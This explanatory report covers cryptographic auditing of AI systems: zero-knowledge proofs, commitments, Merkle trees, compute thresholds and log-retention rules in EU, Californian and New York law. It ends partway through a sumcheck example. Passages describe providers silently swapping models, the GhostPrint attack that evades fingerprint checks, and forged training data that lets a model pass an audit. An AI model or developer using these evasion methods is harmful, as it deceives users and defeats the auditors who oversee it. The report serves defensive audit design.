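# Auditing AI systems with zero-knowledge proofs and multi-party computation: coverage, log retention and audit design

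## What a cryptographic audit of an AI system is meant to show

A cryptographic audit of an AI system uses mathematical evidence to check a developer's claims. The developer might claim that a certain model answered a customer's question, that it was trained on a certain dataset, or that it scored above a certain mark on a test. An outsider could confirm these claims by inspecting the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), the training data, and the logs of what users typed. Developers are rarely willing to hand these over, and privacy law often forbids them to. Two branches of cryptography, zero-knowledge proofs and secure multi-party computation, let the outsider check some claims without being given this material.

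*Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) distinguishes auditability from verifiability. Auditability means that outsiders can confirm claims about a system, trace harm to its source and hold someone to account. Verifiability means that someone can confirm, often by technical means, that a particular claim holds, including the claim that an audit trail is accurate and complete. Most of the cryptography provides verifiability. Whether that amounts to an audit depends on which claims the developer has to prove.

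### Users, evaluators and regulators

A person who uses a large language model over the internet relies on the company to say which model produced the answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from (an API, or application programming interface, lets software send requests to a model). They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services, and that peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Of the 24 endpoints they tested, each one a model as sold by one service, 11 (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially from the official version. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82%, while the resold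 versions scored about 37%. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model supports the suspicion of a swap but does not prove one, and that a low score can have other causes.

Official providers also switch models for safety reasons, and they usually tell users. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, automated monitors send suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2, and the request logs show which model responded. Anthropic labels an answer from a fallback model with that model's name. In both cases, the user has to trust that the provider's label is correct. One restriction on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 originally had no label. It made some answers about AI development less effective in a way "not visible to the user", on an estimated 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later decided to make it visible.

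Small fractions like this are hard to detect from outside. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that users and external auditors typically see only a fixed interface and have no control over internal logging. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a dishonest provider that swaps the model on a small random share of requests. It calls this both the hard case and the economically relevant one, since the provider saves money while most answers remain genuine. A provider can also fine-tune a weaker model to pass fingerprint checks, as in the GhostPrint attack cited in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026).

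Evaluators, the organisations that test models and publish scores, cannot easily tell whether the model they tested is the one the public gets. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this affected tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers screened every prompt, and in Anthropic's own apps the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged ones. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. The testing firm Vals AI published two results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions: 93.18% with Opus answering the flagged prompts, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Both scores are valid for a product sold under one name. Anthropic could also retune the classifiers at any time, which would make either score out of date.

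For regulators, the difficulty starts with training. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training) for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A United States executive order used 10^26 until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that both regimes relied on developers to report their own figures because no technical method existed to check them.

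In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public disclosures by 12 model creators and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete test protocols and missing access. Cryptography can help with missing access, but it cannot fix ambiguous wording, because a claim has to be exact before anyone can prove it.

### What each party keeps secret

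The developer wants to protect its weights, its training data and often the model's design. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how this conflicts with the legal requirement of auditability, which exposes the assets under audit. Traditionally, an independent auditor gets full access. Policharla (2024), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, questions this approach because companies resist opening their models and data even to an auditor, and because auditors have typically been for-profit firms paid by the companies they audit.

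Users want their prompts and the answers to stay private, and every extra copy of a log is another that could leak. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, left a database with over a million log entries, including chat histories, open on the internet without a password (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*).

People discussing AI audits tend to forget that the auditor has secrets too. Its test questions lose their value once the developer has seen them. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of abstract reasoning, keeps some of its tasks private and requires every model provider it tests to agree to retain no data. It declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rule for that model was to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. An auditor that inspects only a sample of records must also hide which ones it will pick until the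 developer can no longer change them.

The regulator has little to keep secret. It wants a result it can rely on without trusting the developer or the developer's paid auditor, and ideally one it can show to the public.

In cryptography, the *prover* makes a claim and supports it, and the *verifier* checks it. In an AI audit, the prover is usually the developer, and the verifier may be an auditor, a regulator or a user.

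### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

Before a developer can prove anything about a hidden model, the developer and the auditor need to agree on which model the proof is about. They do this mainly with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same data always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash.

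A *commitment* adds secrecy to a hash. The developer hashes the data together with a random number and publishes the result. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, say a commitment must be *hiding*, meaning that the published value reveals nothing about the data, and *binding*, meaning that the developer cannot later open it to reveal different data. The random number matters when the data is easy to guess. If a developer published the plain hash of the word "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

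One hash over a long list has a practical drawback, because checking a single item requires the whole list. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose that a developer has four log records, A, B, C and D, and a hash function H. It computes:

- h_A = H(A), h_B = H(B), h_C = H(C), h_D = H(D)
- h_AB = H(h_A, h_B) and h_CD = H(h_C, h_D)
- root = H(h_AB, h_CD)

The developer publishes only the last value, the *Merkle root*. Later the auditor asks for record C. The developer sends C along with h_D and h_AB. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with h_D to get h_CD, combines h_AB with that, and compares the outcome with the published root. If the developer has changed one character of C, the values will not match, and repairing the mismatch would mean breaking the hash function. The auditor never sees A, B or D. (A careful developer mixes a random number into each record first, since h_D would otherwise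 let the auditor test guesses about D.)

Each doubling of the list adds one hash to the path. The path has about 20 hashes for a million records and 30 for a billion, which is less than a kilobyte. Paths this short make Merkle roots practical for training sets and model weights. In the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes one value before training begins. It combines a hash of the model's specification, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the starting weights. The developer can then show that a given batch of data belongs to the declared dataset without disclosing the rest.

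The root of A to D would look normal even if the developer had left out a fifth record, E. If every commitment comes from the developer, it could also fabricate a consistent set of them for "phantom computations" that never took place, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes the data, and a *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about the data is true. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate, and the company wants to keep the model private. So the company publishes a commitment c and tries to prove a statement such as: "I know weights w and a random number r that produce the commitment c, and a model with weights w gets at least 95% of these test cases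 right." Both sides know the commitment and the test cases, but only the company knows w and r, which are called the *witness*.

A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

- **Completeness.** If the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, the verifier accepts only with a stated, very small probability, however the prover cheats.
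- **Zero knowledge.** The exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

Audits of AI models usually need *knowledge soundness*, a stronger form of soundness under which the prover must possess the witness. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with SHA-256. There are more 257-bit inputs than possible hashes, so two inputs must share a hash, and anyone can prove this without being able to name a pair. By the same counting argument, some set of accurate weights that matches the commitment c very likely exists, whether or not the insurance company has ever held it. The proof is therefore useful only because it shows that the company has the weights.

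The small probability in the definition of soundness comes from the verifier's random questions. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the prover first rewrites the computation as equations over a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. Many proof systems reduce these equations to the question of whether two polynomials are equal, which the verifier tests at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points. If the field has about 2^61 elements, a false claim therefore survives one such test with a probability of at most 3/2^61, or about 1.3 × 10^-18. A real proof combines many tests and their error probabilities add up, but the total stays tiny. In most practical systems, the guarantee also assumes that the prover has limited computing power. Specialists call these systems "arguments" rather than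 "proofs", though Balan and colleagues use "zero-knowledge proof" for both.

A *zkSNARK* (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. It needs no exchange of messages, so the developer can publish it once and any number of people can verify it.

A proof takes much longer to produce than to check. According to figures that Xia and colleagues collected, checking takes milliseconds to seconds, while producing the proof takes several orders of magnitude longer than the original computation. The system zkLLM needs almost 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a text of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it reviewed offered such proofs as a product.

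### Secure multi-party computation

A zero-knowledge proof suits cases where one party holds all the secrets. If the auditor's test questions are also secret, the two sides need *secure multi-party computation* (MPC), which lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs and learn only that result. In a common design, each party splits its numbers into random-looking shares, the parties calculate on the shares, and they reassemble only the final answer.

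Multi-party computation could let an evaluator with private questions and a developer with private weights both learn the test score and nothing more. The protocol does not verify that the developer used the same weights it serves to customers. For that, the developer has to show that its input matches a published commitment.

### Three meanings of coverage

A claim that an audit regime "covers" a developer's AI systems can refer to any of three things. The *scope threshold* is the size, computing power or revenue above which a rule applies. *Operation coverage* is the share of a system's operations for which verifiable evidence exists. The *audit rate* is the share of recorded operations that the auditor selects and checks.

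Suppose a developer above the scope threshold answers 10 million requests a day and keeps verifiable evidence for 4 million of them, so its operation coverage is 40%. The auditor checks 4,000 of those 4 million, which is an audit rate of 0.1% but only 0.04% of all requests. If the developer substitutes a cheaper model only on the 6 million requests without evidence, the auditor won't detect it, even at an audit rate of 100%.

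Full operation coverage prevents a developer from hiding tampering in unrecorded requests, but an audit that checks only a small share of requests can still miss it. Suppose the developer records all 10 million requests and tampers with 0.03% of them, the share of traffic in the Fable 5 case. A random sample of 4,000 requests would contain on average 1.2 of the 3,000 altered answers, and could easily contain none.

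Audits of training can have the same structure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer commit to intermediate results in every layer of the model at every training step, and that the auditor then challenge a random selection of them. This would give high operation coverage with a low audit rate.

The scope threshold can make both of the other measures ineffective. The resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied don't need to train any models, so a rule based only on training compute would miss them. Individuals without transparent identity information ran 15 of the 17 services, so it would be hard even to find someone to audit.

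### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that a specified computation was done on committed data. It does not show that the output is good or that the developer ran nothing else. These limits apply to every technique in the field, however fast the proofs become.

Luck and colleagues showed that a developer can cheat an audit if it sees the audit data before committing to a model. The developer forges training data so that honest training on it produces a model that does well on the audit and badly elsewhere. One such model could pass with more than 99% accuracy on the audit set but get less than 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. Every proof in this audit would be valid, because the developer did train on the committed data and the committed model did get those answers right. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not detect the forgery. Of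 the nine published certification schemes they examined, six were at least partly vulnerable.

The remedy is for the developer to commit to its model before the auditor tests it on data that is independent of the model and its training set. Luck and colleagues proved that a protocol of this kind restores the guarantee, up to a small error that the auditor can calculate. The audit is therefore not secure if the auditor reuses questions or takes them from a public benchmark.

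In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue more broadly that technical verification relies on unexamined assumptions to turn messy governance problems into computational ones, that dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and that the public ends up trusting the process too much. The forged-data attack is a good example of such a loophole, but better cryptographic procedure can close it. The objection therefore seems strongest against audits that prove a convenient statement instead of the one that matters.

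Some useful statements are hard to prove privately because checking them requires something outside the computation, such as a doctor's judgment or a laboratory test. Chiesa and colleagues model this outside source as an *oracle*, which answers questions but can't be inspected. They prove that no general method can verify such claims in zero knowledge, even if the verifier can run for far longer than the original computation.

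Their argument uses a huge table of random bits. Each row stands for a possible secret, such as the structure of a molecule, and each column for a test, with a zero meaning that the molecule passed. The prover claims to know a row that is all zeros. A cheat could pick any row, pretend that it is all zeros, and otherwise send exactly the messages an honest prover would send. To tell the two apart, the verifier has to ask the oracle about that row, so it must learn which row it is, and the molecule is no longer secret.

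The result rules out a method that works for every check of this kind, but particular checks may still be possible. A general workaround is for the laboratory or the doctor to sign each answer digitally. The prover can then show in zero knowledge that it holds validly signed answers that support its claim, without the verifier having to question the signer. The signer still sees the questions, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine answers. This matters for AI audits in which a human expert grades the outputs, as in many tests for dangerous knowledge.

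The specified computation can also differ from the one that ran. Most existing proof systems convert a model to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, while the chips used to serve customers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this gap acceptable for proofs about single answers but not for proofs about training, which are meant to establish what operations the hardware performed.

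A proof cannot cover computation that the developer never recorded. A developer could prove 10,000 answers from its committed model and serve the next 10,000 from a cheaper one, or do a second training run in another building. Evidence of either has to come from the machines themselves.

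## What laws and proposals require: scope thresholds, retention periods and access

Most of the legal duties that matter for AI audits come from the European Union's AI Act and two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three use the amount of training computation to decide which developers they cover, but they differ in how they count it, what records they require and who may see those records.

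### How the European Union counts training compute

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems, which are the products companies build from models. A *general-purpose model* can perform many different tasks. As a working criterion, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train and can generate language, images or video.

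Developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have extra duties, mainly to assess and reduce that risk. Under *Article 51* (European Commission's online edition of the Act), a model is presumed to belong in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold because of its capabilities or impact, and it can change the threshold as technology develops. So a developer that proved its model's training stayed below 10^25 FLOP would avoid the presumption but could still face the extra duties.

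The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what goes into the total and offer two ways to estimate it:

- C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that speed they reached.
- C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of training tokens. This approximation is meant for some large language models with a *dense* transformer design, which use every parameter to process every token.

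By the second formula, training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Suppose the developer also used another dense model of the same size to generate 6 trillion tokens of private training text, then discarded most of it. The guidelines count the computation used to generate all of that text, including the discarded part. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, over the threshold.

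A proof about the final training run would miss the discarded text, because that text never entered the training data. Such a proof shows only that the developer used *at least* a certain amount of computation. To show that the total stayed below a limit, the developer has to account for all the other computation that counts toward it. This depends on log completeness, meaning that the log omits nothing that happened.

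The guidelines exclude some computation, such as safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model that the provider distils into a smaller one. They also accept any estimate that the provider believes is accurate within 30%. If a provider reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP but had used 1.17 × 10^25, the estimate could still be acceptable. A cryptographic count would be far more precise than the Commission requires, but that precision is of little use if the list of computations is incomplete.

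### Logs and documents for high-risk systems

The Act's logging rules apply to *high-risk systems*, whether or not they contain a general-purpose model. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, exam grading and biometric identification. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and an AI safety component in a product covered by these laws can also count as high-risk.

These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market by then falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

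*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The events should help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use, but the choice of events is otherwise fairly open. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include the model's version or a hash of its weights, and a log could meet it while leaving out every face that produced no match.

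Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Each must keep only the logs under its control, so an auditor may need to combine two partial logs. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the period.

*Article 18*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, quality management records and declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market, much longer than the logs. For most of that decade, a national authority can read how the system was supposed to work, but the provider may have deleted the logs of what the system did.

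An investigation can easily start after the logs are gone. The Digital Omnibus puts the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, in sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. It can order a company to retain data, but by the time it does, the company may lawfully have deleted any logs older than six months. Even if the company had published a Merkle root of its logs every day, nobody could recover the deleted records from the roots.

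### What the Commission may see

The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 12 for general-purpose models. *Article 53* requires providers to document the model and give the documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request. It does not require them to log the model's answers or which version produced them. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data sources, training compute and energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluations and results. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation requirement.

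These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

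According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for access to the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

In Europe, a developer can't use a zero-knowledge proof to keep its weights from the Commission if the Commission asks for them, which weakens one of the arguments for these proofs. Proofs should be more useful to people who can't demand the weights, including customers, outside evaluators, companies that build on the model, and regulators in other countries. The Commission might still want proofs for routine checks, since it would not have to guard a copy of the weights, but it doesn't have to accept a proof in place of access.

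The implementing regulation also allows gaps in the logs. The Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This can keep an evaluator's test questions secret. However, a dishonest developer could blame other missing records on confidential access by the Commission, so an auditor who relies on complete logs would need the Commission to confirm when its access took place.

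### The European code of practice

Providers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter asks them to fill in a standard form about each model and store it securely for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. (Article 53 itself sets no period, but Article 54 requires the EU representative of a foreign provider to keep a copy of the documentation for ten years.)

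The safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five years. If their model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, they must send a first report within two days of learning of its involvement. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

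The final incident report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. A signatory can do this only if it still has them, but the code sets no minimum period for keeping ordinary traffic before anyone knows an incident has occurred. The code also lets signatories wait for a request from the AI Office before compiling some of the evidence about their risk decisions. This saves paperwork, but a document compiled after a request is weaker evidence than one whose hash the company published when it made the decision.

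### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must all publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

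Under California's SB 53, covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of risks from internal model use. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law requires neither a general log of what a model does nor an independent audit.

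New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended act is law, but its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

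The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more useful to auditors. It required large developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests, and to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. The amendments replaced that approach with one closer to California's.

### A draft treaty with much lower limits

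*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would stop most frontier AI development. The draft has no official status. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and limit further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to declare training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international body, which would monitor the runs. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the American one.

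The draft would also have countries register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2022) and open it to monitoring. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s would fall below the registration limit. Under the Commission's hardware formula, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, it could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days, but would take about four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

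Evidence that a developer's account of its computations is complete matters much more under the draft treaty than under the European and American laws. A developer's slight error about its compute could conceal a banned training run under the treaty, while under those laws it may lead the developer to file the wrong paperwork.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who is covered | What they must record | For how long | Who may see it |
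|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models above about 10^23 FLOP, with extra duties for systemic risk (presumed above 10^25) | Design, data, training compute, energy use; for systemic risk, also evaluations | No period in Article 53; ten years for EU representatives of foreign providers | AI Office and national authorities; the Commission can also demand source code and weights |
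| AI Act, high-risk logs | Providers and deployers, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Automatic logs of relevant events | At least six months | Competent authorities on request |
| AI Act, high-risk documents | Providers, from the same dates | Technical documentation, quality management, declaration of conformity | Ten years after the system goes on the market | National authorities |
| EU code of practice, transparency | Signatories with general-purpose models | Standard form on each model | At least ten years | AI Office and companies that build on the model, on request |
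| EU code of practice, safety | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Architecture, evaluations, safety measures; serious incidents | At least ten years; at least five for incidents | AI Office; national authorities for some incidents |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports and incidents; for large developers, also a risk framework | Five years for redacted material | The public sees redacted versions; Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports |
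| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers above the same two thresholds, from 1 January 2027 | Risk framework, transparency reports, incidents | Five years for redacted material, as in California | The public sees redacted versions; the new state office receives incident reports |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^22 FLOP (banned above 10^24); clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Chips and training runs | Monitoring continues while the cluster operates | International body |

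### No law requires a cryptographic proof

Neither these laws nor the code of practice requires a developer to produce a zero-knowledge proof, take part in a multi-party computation or publish a commitment to its weights. They also do not set a percentage of operations that a developer must prove or an auditor must check.

European law requires one kind of cryptography, the qualified electronic signature. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, documents that providers and the Commission exchange digitally must carry one. The signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the contents are accurate, though it helps to hold a provider responsible for signing a false compute estimate.

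The Act leaves room for proofs. Article 53 lets the Commission specify how providers measure and calculate compute and energy use, so that their documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The Commission could use this power to require a standard record of training runs, and perhaps a proof based on it. Providers that follow neither the code nor a European standard must show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way, and they could include a proof. The Commission does not have to require proofs or accept them.

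Companies that sell proof systems have an interest in presenting them as a way to comply with the AI Act. When they do so on a platform run by the Commission, it is still a vendor's claim. A buyer should ask which article the product is meant to satisfy and what that article requires.

### Which duties can become computations

A developer can prove cryptographically that it has met a duty only if it can express the duty as a calculation on data it has committed to. The number of parameters and the number of items in a training set are easy cases. A score on a fixed set of questions also qualifies if the marking is automatic, as does total compute once someone has settled which computations count. The European and Californian definitions differ, so the same model can have two correct compute totals, and the developer has to specify which one its proof supports.

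A hash identifies a model's weights exactly, but legal categories are less precise. In the code of practice, "model" can refer to many versions of the same model, including versions with different safety measures or access to different tools. The rules apply to a high-risk system that predates them only if its design later changes significantly. A new hash shows that the weights have changed, but someone has to decide whether the change is significant.

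Computation can partly verify that a developer has met a retention requirement. The developer can show that a record from a certain date still exists and matches a hash it published then. It is harder to verify that the log contains the right events, because Article 12 requires logging events "relevant for" identifying risks, and an engineer and a regulator may disagree about which events those are.

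Some duties depend on facts outside the computer. Revenue comes from a company's accounts, energy use from a meter, and the origin of training data from websites and contracts. A proof can use this information only if someone the verifier trusts has signed it. Reporting deadlines also depend on outside facts. They start when a company becomes aware of its model's role in an incident, and only people can testify to when that happened.

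Assessing compliance with the most important safety duties takes judgement. The code of practice calls for "appropriate" safety measures, defined as suitable and necessary for their purpose, and for evaluations that predict how the model will behave outside the test. No calculation on the weights can determine whether a company has met these standards.

A proof can still support part of such a judgement. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave dangerous help on 2% of the questions in a biology test, and argues from this that its safety measures are adequate. If the test can be marked automatically, the developer can prove that the model matching its published commitment produced this result. The regulator still has to decide whether the questions were hard enough, whether they covered the ways people would misuse the model, and whether 2% is low enough.

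## Proving that a committed model produced an output

To prove a test score, or to show a customer which model answered, a developer must first prove that the model behind its published commitment produces a certain text when given a certain prompt. To prove an *inference* (a run of a trained model), the developer commits to the weights, rewrites the network in whole-number arithmetic, proves the matrix multiplications, proves the remaining steps with lookup tables, and combines all of this into one proof.

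The network is usually a *transformer*, the design behind most current language models. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying the lists by matrices of weights. *Non-linear* steps, such as exponentials and divisions, come between the multiplications. The model then scores every possible next token. In *greedy decoding* the server always picks the token with the highest score, while in *sampling* it picks at random, favouring tokens with higher scores.

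### Committing to the weights

A plain Merkle tree lets the developer open individual weights, but a proof of inference involves billions of weights and should reveal none of them. Many recent systems therefore first expand the weights with an error-correcting code, so that changing a single weight changes a large part of the encoded data. The prover computes the Merkle root from the encoded data, and the verifier opens a small number of random positions to check that the prover's later claims about the weights agree with the root.

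Each opened position reveals a little about the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that does not prevent this, and estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable is therefore meant for models with public weights, where it has the advantage that anyone can download the weights and recompute the Merkle root.

A closed model needs a hiding commitment, which mixes random numbers into the data. The auditor can't tell from the commitment alone which model was committed, so they have to connect the commitment to something they know, such as a test whose answers came with proofs under the same commitment.

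### From floating-point numbers to a finite field

Models normally run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. This rounding makes the result depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding the first sum drops the 1, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. The equations in a proof must have a single right answer, so the prover works with whole numbers.

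A prover can store a weight of 0.37 in units of 1/128, as 47, and an input of 1.5 in units of 1/16, as 24. Their product is 1,128 in units of 1/2,048, or about 0.551, compared with the exact answer of 0.555. To get back to units of 1/128, the prover divides by 16 and drops the remainder. Since 1,128 = 16 × 70 + 8, the result is 70. The proof must also show that the remainder is between 0 and 15. Otherwise a dishonest prover could write 1,128 = 16 × 60 + 168, which is also true, and continue with 60.

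The whole numbers have to fit into a finite field, where counting returns to zero at a prime p. This gives a prover another way to cheat. For example, 3 × 5 equals 1 modulo 7, because 15 is 1 more than 2 × 7, so a prover could pass off 1 as the answer. To prevent this, the proof needs a bound at every step showing that the true values stay below p.

Solberg uses a prime of about 2^31, because numbers of that size fit into a single machine word, which the chip handles quickly. Intermediate values can come close to this limit. Adding up 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can give 2^29, and one of the sums in a long text can reach 2^30. The older systems zkLLM and zkGPT use much larger primes, which leave room for any intermediate value but make each operation take more computation.

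### Freivalds' check

A verifier could check a matrix product by multiplying the matrices again, but that would take as much work as the original computation. Freivalds' check, a method from the 1970s, is much cheaper. Suppose the prover claims that AB = C, where

- A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
- B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]]
- C = [[4, 4], [10, 8]]

The verifier picks a random list of numbers, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it:

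- Br = (2, 5), so A(Br) = (12, 26)
- Cr = (12, 26)

The two results agree. If the prover had changed the first entry of C from 4 to 5, Cr would be (13, 26) and the verifier would reject the claim.

If the verifier draws the entries of r at random from a field with p elements, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. The prover must fix C before it learns r. A prover that knew r = (1, 2) in advance could replace the first row of C, (4, 4), with (6, 3), since both rows give 12 when multiplied by r.

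The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, and Freivalds' check takes about 50 million. But the verifier still has to read all three matrices, and one of them usually contains the secret weights.

### Sumcheck

*Sumcheck*, a protocol from the early 1990s, lets the verifier check a matrix product without reading the matrices. It reduces a claim about the whole product to a claim about one value of A and one value of B, which the prover can support with its commitments.

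The first step is to turn each matrix into a polynomial. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. The polynomial A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y gives the entries of A when x is the row and y the column: A(0, 0) = 1, A(0, 1) = 2, A(1, 0) = 3 and A(1, 1) = 4. The other two matrices become

- B(y, z) = 2 − y − 2z + 3yz
- C(x, z) = 4 + 6x − 2xz

A polynomial also has values at points where the matrix has no entries, such as x = 2. The rule for multiplying matrices also holds at these points: C(x, z) = A(x, 0)B(0, z) + A(x, 1)B(1, z) for every x and z.

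Suppose the verifier picks x = 2 and z = 3. From the claimed product it computes C(2, 3) = 4. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover leaves y open and sends the polynomial g(y) = A(2, y)B(y, 3) = 8y² + 36y − 20.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = −20 + 24 = 4, as it should be.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 10, and computes g(10) = 1,140.
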